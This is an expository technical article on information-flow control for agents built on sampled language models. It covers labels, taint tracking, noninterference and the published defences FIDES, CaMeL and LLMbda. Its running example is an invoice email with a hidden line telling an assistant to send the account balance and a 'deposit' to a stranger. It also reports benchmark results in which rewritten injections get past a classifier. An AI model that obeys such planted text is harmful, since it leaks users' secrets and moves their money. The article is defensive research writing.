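# Quantitative information flow in systems that contain sampled language models

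## Secrets, trust and the language model as a random component

Information flow theory is the part of computer security concerned with what happens to data after a program has read it. It covers what an observer can learn about a secret from the program's behaviour, and what an outsider can change in that behaviour by supplying bad input. Its quantitative branch measures how much information leaks, usually in bits, rather than only whether any does. Ordinary access control, such as a file permission, determines which programs may open a file, but, as Sabelfeld and Myers pointed out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (2003), it doesn't limit what those programs then do with the contents.

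The theory began with programs whose steps an analyst could read. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning worked with assignments, conditionals and loops, and could state which variables each one moved information between. Many systems now contain a different kind of component, a large language model, which generates text by random sampling. That text then determines what the system does next.

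### An assistant with a mailbox and a bank account

Suppose an assistant handles one person's email and bills. It has four tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them. They are for reading email, looking up the account balance, sending email and sending money. The user types, "Pay the plumber's invoice that came this morning, then tell my accountant what is left in the account."

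Anyone can write to the mailbox, so the invoice is text from a stranger. Below the amount due, it has a line in white letters on a white background, instructing whoever processes the invoice to mail the account balance to a second address and pay a "deposit" into a second account. If the assistant complies, it reveals a secret and moves money on a stranger's instructions.

Attackers already write such emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate both AI assistants and the people they serve. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud from October 2026 whose messages contained hidden instructions for email-reading agents.

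### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality means that secret data doesn't reach the wrong reader, so here the stranger must not learn the balance. Integrity means that untrusted data doesn't determine a privileged action, so the stranger's text must not move the money. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Kenneth Biba with noticing that integrity is the mirror image of confidentiality, because it keeps information from flowing in from inappropriate sources rather than out to inappropriate destinations.

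Li, Mao and Zdancewic explain this symmetry in *Information Integrity Policies*. A confidentiality policy limits who may read a piece of data and where it may go in future, while an integrity policy limits who may write it and where it may have come from. They use one formal condition, noninterference, for both. It divides a program's inputs and outputs into two classes and requires that changing the inputs in one class leave the outputs in the other unchanged. This condition protects the balance if the classes are "secret" and "public", and the payment if they are "tainted" and "untainted".

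Integrity does not exactly mirror confidentiality, however, and the difference matters more for language models than it did for the programs of 2003. A system can violate integrity without any outside contact, simply by computing the wrong thing. If the user types "pay 125" and the assistant pays 1,250, no untrusted data was involved, so a rule about data sources would not catch the error. Li and colleagues therefore consider integrity defined only by information flow weaker than practice needs. Language models do make such mistakes, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues note in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that a misread request can do the same harm as an attack. Even a perfect flow guarantee for the assistant would establish who could have influenced a payment, but not whether the payment was right.

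### Labels, sources and sinks

To enforce either property, a system has to keep a label on each piece of data, which records how secret the data is and how much trust its source deserves. With two levels of each, there are four labels, and the assistant handles data with all four.

| Data | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | public | trusted |
| The account balance | secret | trusted |
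| The plumber's email | public | untrusted |
| A reply drafted from the email and the balance | secret | untrusted |

(Treating the user's request as public is a modelling choice, one that Costa and colleagues also make by default.)

The labels are ordered, and we write $A \sqsubseteq B$ when data labelled $A$ may flow to a place labelled $B$. Public data may flow to secret places, so public $\sqsubseteq$ secret. Trusted data may flow to untrusted places, so trusted $\sqsubseteq$ untrusted. Untrusted is the higher label because a higher label means more restrictions, and untrusted data needs restricting. One pair of labels is below another when $\sqsubseteq$ holds for both secrecy and trust. Trusted public data is therefore at the bottom and untrusted secret data is at the top. The balance and the email are in between, and neither may flow to a place that carries the other's label.

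When a program combines two pieces of data with labels $A$ and $B$, the result's label is their join, written $A \sqcup B$, which is the least label that covers both. Combining the balance with the email gives a result labeled secret and untrusted, a label that neither of them had. An ordering in which every two labels have a join is called a label lattice.

Denning argues that permitted flows must form a lattice because any other table of flows would be inconsistent. If data may move from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$, forbidding the direct move from $A$ to $C$ achieves nothing, since a program can copy the data through $B$. If a program may store $a + b$ in some variable but not $a$, it can store $a$ there anyway by setting $b$ to zero. And if $a$ and $b$ may each flow to $C$, their combination must be allowed there too, because a program could copy them one at a time and then combine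 them. A join can only keep a label where it is or raise it, which is the source of label creep.

Two levels of secrecy are too coarse for this assistant, because if the balance is "secret" and outgoing mail is "public", the accountant can never get the figure. Costa and colleagues therefore also use sets of people as labels. A secrecy label lists the permitted readers, and the join of two labels is their intersection. If the user and the accountant may read the balance, and the user and the plumber may read the invoice correspondence, then only the user may read a text that draws on both. A trust label can likewise list everyone who may have written the data, and the join is then the union.

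Labelled data enters at a source, here the mailbox, the balance lookup or the user's keyboard. A sink is an action or output that a policy guards, here sending mail or sending money. The policy sets the conditions that labels must meet at the sink. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that an authorised user, administrator or developer must set the policy, and that nothing the agent reads while it runs may make the policy more permissive.

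Costa and colleagues give two policies that fit the assistant well. A trusted-action rule allows a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments carry a trusted label. A permitted-reader rule allows data out through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. With only the permitted-reader rule, the stranger's email could still trigger a message, but that message could not send the balance to the stranger. With only the trusted-action rule, the balance could go to an unlisted address, but only if no untrusted text had influenced the decision, in which case the user presumably intended it.

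Applied strictly, the trusted-action rule also blocks the payment the user asked for, because the account number comes from the plumber's email, which is untrusted.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text, its context, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for", after which "all" gets a probability of 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. For a context $c$, the probability of a whole output $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is the product of the separate draws:

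$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid c,\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Each factor depends on the whole context and every earlier draw, so one unlikely token near the start can change the rest of the output. In information-theoretic terms, the model is a channel, a table that gives the probability of each output for each input, although this table is too large to write out.

Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how far the draws stray from the most probable token. At temperature zero the software always picks that token, which in theory makes the output a fixed function of the input. However, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the models companies serve over the internet still give varying answers to the same input even then.

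This randomness is a problem for security. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with a processor's memory protection, which blocks a forbidden operation every time. A model that correctly refuses 99 times in 100 still fails once, and the attacker in the example can retry by sending another invoice.

### The agent loop

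Christodorescu and colleagues use "agent" to mean a model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The software running the loop puts the user's request and descriptions of the available tools into the model's context. The model still outputs only tokens, but the software can parse outputs in a certain format as tool calls, which contain a tool's name and arguments. The software runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model produces a final answer. The model and its loop together form the agent's planner.

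For the plumber's invoice, a run without mishap goes like this:

1. The model samples a call that reads the plumber's email. The software appends the email to the conversation, hidden line included.
2. The model samples a call that sends 125 to the account number on the invoice.
3. The model samples a call that looks up the balance, and the software appends the figure.
4. The model samples a call that emails the figure to the accountant, and then a closing message to the user.

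In a conventional payment program, a programmer writes the line that mails the balance, and an auditor can trace where the recipient's address comes from. Here the model samples both the address and the choice between sending mail and sending money, so it determines where information goes as well as transforming it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent as putting together many programs on the fly, which leaves no fixed program to analyse. The software around the model can still refuse to run a sampled tool call, because the call is only a request.

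To decide whether to refuse, it needs to know what the request depends on. The basic difficulty is that any token in the context can affect any token in the output, and no program text shows how. The hidden line, the user's request and the balance all arrive in a single stream of tokens, and the model computes each new distribution from the whole stream. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different internal states, so every part of a prompt leaves some trace in the state. That trace may not change the output. The plumber's letterhead, for example, almost certainly has no bearing on the accountant's address. But a guarantee has to cover every possible influence, and there is no practical way to rule this one out from the model's weights.

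### Prompt injection and AgentDojo

Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in data that a model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. Simon Willison, a software developer, named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The assistant has all three. It also has a payment tool, which the stranger could use for theft without needing any private data, so Willison's combination covers confidentiality better than integrity.

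The assistant also cannot ignore all instructions that it finds in data. For example, an untrusted email may contain the instruction "Pay 125 to this account within 14 days", which the user wants the assistant to follow. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a harmful injection from a useful update to the task by where the text came from and how much it changes the task.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has become a standard test for such attacks. It simulates office, team-chat, travel and banking environments with 97 user tasks, and pairs these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings). One banking task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker's goal is to have as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account. Ordinary code checks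 the outcomes to produce three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without adversarial side effects. Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

These scores are frequencies over particular attacks, and they can change considerably when the attacks change. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the injections, with success or failure as the only feedback. PIGuard, a classifier that had stopped every stock attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, let 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeed. Progent, which restricts tool calls, remained effective. Attacks also worked much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the content called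 for.

Attack success also depends on where the text is placed. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo, placing byte-identical text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. Moving the text from the output to the description raised attack success from 8.8% to 74.6% against Gemini-3-Flash but lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% against GPT-4.1.

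The utility scores also have problems. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that the planted text in the bill-paying task overwrote the bill, so an agent could fail the task without obeying the attacker. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that current benchmarks rarely include tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it read earlier in the task. A design that forbids such dependence will therefore probably lose less utility on AgentDojo than in a real mailbox.

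## Taint tracking around a model call

Taint tracking carries labels along with data while a program runs, so every result has the labels of the data it came from. Researchers worked out the rules in the 1970s for programs made of assignments and branches. Most of those rules apply to an agent unchanged, but a model call needs its own rule.

### Assignments and branches

An assignment such as `total = balance + fee` moves information directly from `balance` and `fee` to `total`, which Denning calls an explicit flow. The tracker gives `total` the join of the labels of `balance` and `fee`.

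A branch can move information without copying anything. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give this example, in which `x` is either 0 or 1:

```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

The program only assigns constants to `y`, yet `y` ends up equal to `x`. This is an implicit flow. The assistant with the mailbox would cause one by running `if balance < 125: send_email(plumber, "May I pay next week?")`. The email's text contains nothing secret, but if the email arrives, the plumber can infer that the balance is below 125.

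To catch implicit flows, the tracker keeps a program-counter label, which is the label of the data that decided which instruction is now running. Denning credits the idea to J. S. Fenton, who built it into an abstract computer called the Data Mark Machine. On entering a branch, the machine saves the current program-counter label on a stack and then joins the condition's label to it. On leaving the branch, it restores the saved label. If $pc$ is the program-counter label and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ are the labels of the operands, then

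$$\text{label(result)} = pc \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n$$

Inside the branch that depends on the balance, $pc$ is secret, so the email to the plumber is secret too and the permitted-reader rule blocks it. After the branch, $pc$ becomes public again.

Denning and Denning moved the check into the compiler. For each conditional, their compiler checks that the condition's label may flow to every variable that either branch could assign. This covers branches that never run, but it also rejects some harmless programs. For example, if `z` may not flow to `y`, the compiler rejects `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`, although the assignment can never run. They show that no procedure can accept exactly the secure programs, because it would also have to solve the halting problem.

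### The join rule for a model call

A language model has no arms for a compiler to inspect. It may copy an account number out of an email, which resembles an explicit flow, or the email may lead it to call one tool rather than another, which resembles an implicit one. The tracker cannot tell which happened, so it gives the response the join of the labels of everything in the context:

$$\text{label(response)} = \bigsqcup_{m \,\in\, \text{context}} \text{label}(m)$$

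*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as the only assumption currently available when a model's input mixes several sources.

Costa and colleagues build the rule into a short planner. Its state consists of the conversation history $h$ and a label $\ell_\sigma$, the join of the labels of all messages so far. When a new message $m$ with label $\ell$ arrives, the numbered lines of their pseudocode do the following:

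- Line 3 unpacks the state into $h$ and $\ell_\sigma$.
- Line 4 appends $m$ to the history.
- Line 5 computes the new history label, $\ell' = \ell_\sigma \sqcup \ell$.
- Line 6 branches on the kind of message.
- Line 7 handles a user message or a tool result. The planner requests a model query on the whole history, with label $\ell'$. The list of tools gets the lowest label because it does not depend on the history.
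- Line 8 handles a tool call that the model has sampled. The planner requests that call, and gives the call and each of its arguments the label $\ell$.
- Line 9 handles a final answer, which goes to the user with label $\ell$.

A surrounding loop carries out the model's tool requests. It applies the join rule to each model response and checks the policy before running any tool. A tool's result and any data the tool writes both get the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read.

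On the plumber's invoice, the labels develop as follows.

| Message | Its label | History label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | public, trusted | public, trusted |
| Call to read the email | public, trusted | public, trusted |
| The plumber's email | public, untrusted | public, untrusted |
| Call to pay 125 | public, untrusted | public, untrusted |
| Payment receipt | public, untrusted | public, untrusted |
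| Call to look up the balance | public, untrusted | public, untrusted |
| The balance | secret, untrusted | secret, untrusted |
| Call to email the accountant | secret, untrusted | secret, untrusted |

Under the trusted-action rule, the run ends at the fourth row because the payment call is untrusted. The remaining rows assume a laxer policy that allows the payment. The balance is untrusted even though the bank supplied it, because the model made the call that fetched it with the stranger's email in its context, and the stranger might have influenced which account the model looked up.

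The order of the requests matters. If the user had asked for the accountant's message first, the assistant could have looked up the balance and sent it while the history was still trusted, and only the payment would have failed.

The join rule is sound because the response's label is at least as high as the label of any part of the context that influenced it. This argument doesn't depend on the model's weights, temperature or resistance to injection. A hidden line in the email can induce the model to request a payment, but the request will still be labelled untrusted.

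However, Costa and colleagues prove only explicit secrecy for their loop, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy means that along any fixed sequence of steps, changing the secret data does not change the public data those steps produce. An outsider who can observe which tools the assistant called, or in what order, may still learn something about the secret data. They accept this risk because eliminating it would, in effect, forbid every tool that writes public data once any tool has read a secret. Their proof also treats the model as a deterministic function.

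### Label creep

Once an untrusted email enters the history, every later model response and every tool call the model requests is untrusted, because a join cannot lower a label. With two levels of secrecy and two of trust, the label can rise at most twice before it reaches the top of the lattice. *APPA* (2026), a design that keeps a single label for an agent's whole run, gives the general result that a label over a finite lattice changes only finitely many times. In the table above, the label reaches the top with the third tool call, after which all responses and tool calls have the same label.

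Many of the resulting refusals are false alarms. FIDES, a fuller design by Costa and colleagues, starts from the planner above and keeps some untrusted tool results out of the model's context. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 140 scenarios in which the source data did not propagate to the sink, and FIDES still flagged 94 of them.

Label creep predates agents. Denning describes ADEPT-50, which gave each process the join of the labels of all the files it had opened and never lowered that label. A planner's history label behaves much the same way. A conventional program can avoid some of the creep by tracking branches individually, as Fenton's machine did, but a replanning agent cannot. *Trident* (2026) explains that a branch in an interpreted program eventually ends, whereas a planner that decides again after each observation never leaves the branch. For example, the assistant chooses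 to pay after reading the email, then chooses to look up the balance from a history that includes the email, and so on until the end of the task. The history label serves as the program-counter label and never returns to an earlier value.

Retrying after an error doesn't remove taint if the agent keeps the history. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an agent that writes code, runs it and asks the model for a new version when the code fails. If a failed attempt read untrusted data, every later version is tainted, including the one that finally works.

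An agent can regain explicit branches by writing its plan before it reads untrusted text. *SPA* (2026) checks such a plan step by step with the same formula Fenton's machine used. For a loop over a collection of emails, it joins the collection's label to $pc$ only while checking the loop's body, so steps outside the body need not inherit that label. The plan may also call a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. The value this model returns carries the labels of its inputs and of $pc$. This approach works for "summarise my emails and send me the summary", but less well for "do what the plumber asks", because the steps of that task depend on text the planner has not yet read.

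### The skipped-branch leak

There is also a way to defeat a tracker that raises labels at run time, and it involves no language model. Fenton devised the program and Denning reproduced it. Here it is with the balance as the secret:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
```

The tracker starts both variables as public and raises a variable's label when the program assigns to it inside a secret branch.

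| | Balance above 10,000 | Balance of 10,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| After the third line | `tmp` is False and secret | `tmp` is True and public |
| After the fourth line | `rich` is True and public | `rich` is False and public |

In the left-hand column, the assignment on the fourth line does not run, so `rich` keeps its original value and its public label. In the right-hand column, the assignment runs, but its condition, `tmp`, is public, so `rich` stays public. Either way, `rich` is labelled public but holds the answer to a question about the balance. A further line, `if rich: send_email(stranger, "rich")`, would pass the check.

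The fault is in the third line of the right-hand column, where `tmp` stays unchanged because the balance is low. The unchanged value reveals information about the balance, but a purely dynamic tracker misses this because no assignment ran for it to taint. Fenton's original machine avoided the problem by fixing each variable's label in advance and blocking writes to public variables from secret branches. The leak appears once labels can change along with the variables' contents.

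Denning's solution was to have the compiler insert an instruction after the third line to raise the label of `tmp`, whether or not the assignment ran. This again requires the compiler to be able to analyze the branch that was not taken.

One run of this program reveals only one bit, but a longer program can repeat this for each bit of the balance. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, warn that naively adding changeable labels to a purely dynamic tracker can open a high-bandwidth covert channel.

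Garby and colleagues found the same flaw in the interpreter of CaMeL, an agent design in which a model writes a program from the user's request and an interpreter runs it while tracking labels. The interpreter keeps a program-counter label and correctly blocks an email sent directly inside a branch on the balance. However, it raises a variable's label only on the branch it takes, so it allows the two-variable version. A retry loop outside the interpreter also lets the leak repeat. An attacker would still need to get the model to write such a program, and the model never reads untrusted data directly. Garby and colleagues did not demonstrate a theft, but the flaw means that a public label in CaMeL does not prove that a value is independent of the secrets.

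### The no-high-upgrade check

The standard repair is to stop the program before it creates a variable whose label depends on the branch taken. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, showed that a check at run time can enforce noninterference without any analysis of the program text. Garby and colleagues call their rule "no-high-upgrade". Before an assignment to a variable $v$, the tracker requires

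$$pc \sqsubseteq \text{label}(v)$$

where $\text{label}(v)$ is the label that $v$ already has. If the balance is above 10,000, the third line of the program tries to assign to a public variable while $pc$ is secret, and the program stops there. With a lower balance it runs to the end. An outsider who notices the stop can still learn one bit, which the usual form of the guarantee tolerates.

The price is that harmless programs stop too. In a second paper from the same year, *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, Austin and Flanagan give an example in which `x` is secret:

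```
y = True
if x: y = False
y = True
return y
```

This program returns True whatever `x` is, but the check stops it at the second line whenever `x` is true. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues point out that this happens even if the program never uses the upgraded variable again.

Austin and Flanagan's permissive upgrade instead allows the assignment and marks the variable as partially leaked. The program stops only if it later uses that variable in a sensitive operation, such as branching on it. The example above then runs to the end, and the leaking program still stops, but only at its fourth line. Austin and Flanagan prove that every run that completes under the strict check also completes under the permissive one.

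A programmer can prevent that stop with an annotation that makes `tmp` secret in both runs before the branch tests it. Austin and Flanagan propose finding these annotations automatically by observing an application in use. They expect the set of annotations to stop growing because a program is finite, and they spread the burden over many users. An agent that writes a new program for every request cannot rely on this approach, since each program may run only once.

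### Conversation history as a variable

A program can write to and read from a conversation history, so the history needs the same check. Garby and colleagues apply it in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which each conversation has a label. In one of their examples, a program first prompts the model to remember that `x` is false. If a secret value is true, the program also sends the prompt "Set x = true". In either case, it then asks the model for `x`.

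The LLMbda interpreter stops the program at the conditional prompt because $pc$ is secret while the history is still public. Without this check, the history would become secret in one run and stay public in the other, and a public answer of "false" would reveal the secret.

The check permits a program to send secret data to the model from outside any secret branch, because the history's label then rises in every run and its rise reveals nothing. It forbids sending any prompt, even a harmless one, from inside a secret branch while the history is public. A program can avoid being stopped by sending a message marked secret before the branch.

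LLMbda also lets a program leave the branch in which a planner is otherwise stuck. `clear` empties the history, and `fork` works on a temporary copy that the program then discards. `clear` lowers the history's label only to the current $pc$, not to the bottom of the lattice. The interpreter runs any code the model writes with the history's label as its $pc$, so code that the model wrote after reading the stranger's email cannot make its own history trusted by clearing it.

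In the simple planner of Costa and colleagues, the history passes this check automatically, since its label already covers the data behind each decision. Stored files are less protected, because the loop changes a file's label only when a tool writes to the file. Suppose a policy lets the assistant edit a list of known payees even in an untrusted context, and a line an attacker has hidden in that context leads it not to delete an old account number. No tool writes to the list, so it keeps its trusted label even though the attacker caused the number to stay on it. This is the same kind of leak as the skipped-branch leak, except that the skipped step is a tool call instead of an assignment and the label tracks trust instead of secrecy.

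### Choosing what to label

A designer also has to choose how much data each label covers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that token boundaries do not determine which stretches of text should share a label, even though labelling individual tokens looks most precise. It suggests using existing boundaries, such as messages and their roles or, for a web agent, the site each text came from. Costa and colleagues allow a separate label for each field in a structured tool result. SPA labels the variables in a plan, and APPA labels the entire run. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced an experimental version of FIDES for its Agent Framework that labels every piece of content.

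A model call discards the fine-grained labels on parts of its context, because the response gets a single label, the join of them all. Those labels are still useful for deciding what enters the context. For instance, the mail server records who sent the plumber's email, so the sender field can be trusted even though the body can't. If the software shows the model only the sender, the history stays trusted.

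A field's label has to cover how the tool selected the record as well as who wrote the field. Trident points out that if a tool finds an email by searching message bodies, whoever wrote those bodies can affect which email it returns. The sender field of the result is then untrusted too, although nobody tampered with it.

### Text that loses its label

All of this depends on labels staying attached to the text, and ordinary programming can detach them. Suppose a developer builds the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, by inserting the subject line of the latest email into a template, which produces a plain string. Costa and colleagues trust system prompts and tool descriptions by default, so the stranger's subject line would enter the context with the lowest label, and the tracker would treat every later action as trusted. The attacks by Sakib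 and colleagues use tool descriptions, which this default also trusts.

*Agent Audit* (2026) scans source code for such mistakes before the agent runs. It flags user input that reaches a system prompt through Python's string templates or concatenation. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes a string type that keeps a record of its origin through each string operation and is checked when the text reaches a tool call. The proposal is an untested sketch, and it checks only the path that a run takes. A string type also could not carry the record through the model, which returns newly sampled text, so the software would have to apply the join rule to each response separately.

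Labels can also disappear between runs. Denning splits Fenton's program between two processes that share a variable. The leak survives even if neither process lowers its program-counter label, because the second process starts without the first one's label. An assistant that keeps notes from one day to the next has the same problem. Storing a label with each note covers what the assistant wrote, but not its decisions to leave things out. As a precaution, Trident treats everything that earlier agent tasks wrote to as untrusted when a new task begins.

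## Noninterference when outputs are sampled

A tracker could assign labels by any rules. To judge whether its rules keep secrets out of public outputs, we need a definition of secrecy that doesn't depend on labels. The usual definition is noninterference, but it was designed for deterministic programs, so we must modify it before applying it to a component that samples.

### Comparing two runs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference. For a program $f$ that takes a public input $p$ and a secret $s$ and returns a public output, the condition is

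$$f(p, s) = f(p, s') \quad \text{for all } p, s, s'$$

Noninterference requires that if the assistant runs once with 4,310 in the account and once with 90, with everything else the same, what the plumber and the stranger can observe is the same in both runs.

A single run cannot show whether a system satisfies noninterference, because a system that leaks and one that doesn't can produce the same transcript. Suppose the assistant emails the plumber, "May I pay next week?" If it would have sent that email whatever the user's bank balance, the email reveals nothing about the balance. If it sends the email only when money is short, the email reveals that money is short.

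*Noninterference*, a tutorial with machine-checked examples, considers a definition based on a single run, under which a program is secure if its public output never equals its secret input. A program that prints the secret plus one meets this definition, although anyone can recover the secret by subtracting one, while a program that always prints 0 fails it because the secret might be 0.

A tracker observes only one run, but a public label is in effect a claim about other runs, the ones in which the secret was different. In the skipped-branch leak, that claim is false even though the tracker handles every executed instruction correctly.

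### Why comparing sets of outputs fails

The equation above fails for a sampled model because two runs usually produce different outputs even with the same secret. An obvious fix is to compare the sets of possible outputs and call a program secure if every secret allows the same set.

Suppose a secret balance is a whole number from 0 to 9,999. A model prints it with probability 0.99 and otherwise prints a number drawn uniformly from the same range. Every balance then has the same set of possible outputs, so the model passes a noninterference test that compares only these sets. But an observer who initially considers all balances equally likely can raise the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 10,000 to 0.990001 by repeating the number the model printed.

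Comparing the sets of outputs possible under different secrets is a nearly uninformative test for language models. The function that turns a model's scores into token probabilities never returns exactly zero, so every text is a possible output for every context unless the software discards unlikely tokens. Without that filtering, any model would pass, however much the secret changed its output probabilities.

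Early definitions of noninterference had the same weakness when applied to systems whose designers had left some choices open. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* describes the "refinement paradox", in which a system satisfies a security condition but a more specific version of it does not. For example, a specification that permits any number from 0 to 9,999 as output can satisfy the condition, even though a program that always prints the balance meets that specification.

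### Equal distributions

The better repair takes account of how likely each output is. Probabilistic noninterference requires, for every output $o$,

$$P(o \mid p, s) = P(o \mid p, s') \quad \text{for all } p, s, s'$$

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) credits the idea to a 1990 paper by James Gray. If we write the program as a channel, with a row of probabilities for each secret, all the rows must be identical. The model that usually prints the balance now fails by a wide margin, because it prints 4310 with probability 0.990001 when that is the balance and 0.000001 otherwise.

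The condition allows no difference in probability, however small. If one balance leads to "yes" with probability 0.500 and another with probability 0.501, the program violates the condition, although an observer would need a great many runs to notice. A model with the balance in its context will almost never satisfy the condition, because changing the balance normally shifts the token probabilities at least slightly. A program can therefore realistically satisfy it only if the model produces its output without the secret, or if the program keeps the model's response from affecting public outputs. For this reason, the join rule marks the whole response secret, regardless of how much the secret affected it.

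### Fixing the random seed

One can also avoid probabilities by fixing the random numbers that the sampler uses. A program usually generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. With the seed $r$ fixed, the output is an ordinary function $f(p, s, r)$, and the original definition applies.

Costa and colleagues assume for FIDES that the model is a deterministic function. The first version of the LLMbda paper, from February 2026, made the same assumption. In that version, Garby and colleagues defended determinism as the right setting for a "what if" question, in which only the secret changes and everything else, including the model's behaviour, stays the same. Fixing the seed is the natural way to make a sampled model satisfy this assumption.

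If $f(p,s,r) = f(p,s',r)$ for every seed $r$, then the outputs under $s$ and $s'$ have the same distribution, because exactly the same seeds produce each output $o$ under both secrets.

The converse is false. A counterexample is a program that takes a secret bit, flips a fair coin, and prints their exclusive or, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match.

| Secret bit | Output if the coin is 0 | Output if the coin is 1 | Probability of printing 1 |
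|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The output has the same distribution for either value of the secret, so an observer who doesn't know the coin learns nothing about the secret from the output. But for either fixed value of the coin, changing the secret changes the output, so the seeded definition rejects a secure method of encryption. That definition would be right if the observer might know the seed, because the seed and the output together reveal the secret bit.

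An agent's output can also depend on a secret without revealing it, even if the agent encrypts nothing. Suppose a program discusses the secret balance with the model in a temporary copy of the conversation, asks one extra question there if the balance is low, and then deletes the copy. It then asks the model for a one-word greeting. If all the calls draw on one list of random numbers, the extra question uses some of them up, and the greeting may change. The greeting's distribution stays the same, so an observer who cannot predict the random numbers learns nothing about the balance from it.

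The February model was also limited because it made each response a function of the conversation alone, so the language model had to give identical answers to identical conversations. Under that assumption, a program would gain nothing by asking the same question in five separate copies and taking the majority answer, although doing so can be useful with a real sampled model.

### Outcomes with probabilities in LLMbda

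In July 2026 Garby and colleagues published a version of LLMbda that replaces the deterministic model with one described by a table of weights, which gives the probability of each response to each conversation. Running a program produces a value, a final conversation, a list of the responses received and a weight for the run. Ordinary steps have weight 1, and each response multiplies the run's weight by its probability. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the weights of all the runs that end in it.

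They work through a program that twice asks the model to flip a coin with a 0.3 chance of heads, and then returns the number of heads. There are four runs:

| Responses | Value returned | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 2 | 0.09 |
| heads, tails | 1 | 0.21 |
| tails, heads | 1 | 0.21 |
| tails, tails | 0 | 0.49 |

The two middle runs return the same value but count as different outcomes, because the final conversation records which flip came up heads. If the program makes each flip in a temporary copy of the conversation, the final conversation doesn't include this record, and the two runs count as a single outcome, which has probability 0.42.

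These four probabilities add up to 1. In general, the probabilities of a program's outcomes can add up to less than 1, because some runs never return a value. A program may loop forever or stop with an error, such as the one the interpreter raises when a label check fails. A list of outcome probabilities that adds up to 1 or less is called a subdistribution, and the difference between the sum and 1 is the probability that the program returns no value.

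A definition of security must specify how to treat this shortfall. Requiring it to be the same for every secret would rule out the no-high-upgrade check, which by design can stop a run under one secret but not under another. Ordinary noninterference proofs for such trackers are termination-insensitive. They require equal outputs only when both runs finish, and do not cover what an observer could learn when a run fails to finish.

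### Fitting two subdistributions under one

With probabilities it is less obvious how to ignore the runs that stop. One can't just compare the finished runs, because the secret may have affected which runs finished. The July definition is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, abbreviated TIPNI. Take two inputs that differ only in data the observer may not see, and let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the subdistributions of what the observer sees. They are compatible if there is a third subdistribution $\omega$, with total mass at most 1, such that

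$$\mu_0(o) \le \omega(o) \quad \text{and} \quad \mu_1(o) \le \omega(o) \quad \text{for every output } o$$

The smallest candidate for $\omega$ takes the larger of the two probabilities at each output, so there is a quick test:

$$\sum_o \max(\mu_0(o), \mu_1(o)) \le 1$$

Suppose the assistant can answer "paid" or "pending", with these probabilities:

| | "paid" | "pending" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
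| Balance 4,310 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Balance 90 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Larger of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The larger values add up to exactly 1, so the pair is compatible. A program could produce this pair by first asking the model to choose between the two words without showing it the balance, which gives each word with probability 0.5. A later step then uses the balance only to stop some of the runs. It stops two fifths of the "pending" runs when the balance is 4,310, and one fifth of the "paid" runs when the balance is 90.

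If the first row is instead 0.7 and 0.2, the larger values are 0.7 and 0.5, which add up to 1.2. No choice made without the balance could produce "paid" 70% of the time and "pending" 50% of the time, so the balance must have affected the answer itself.

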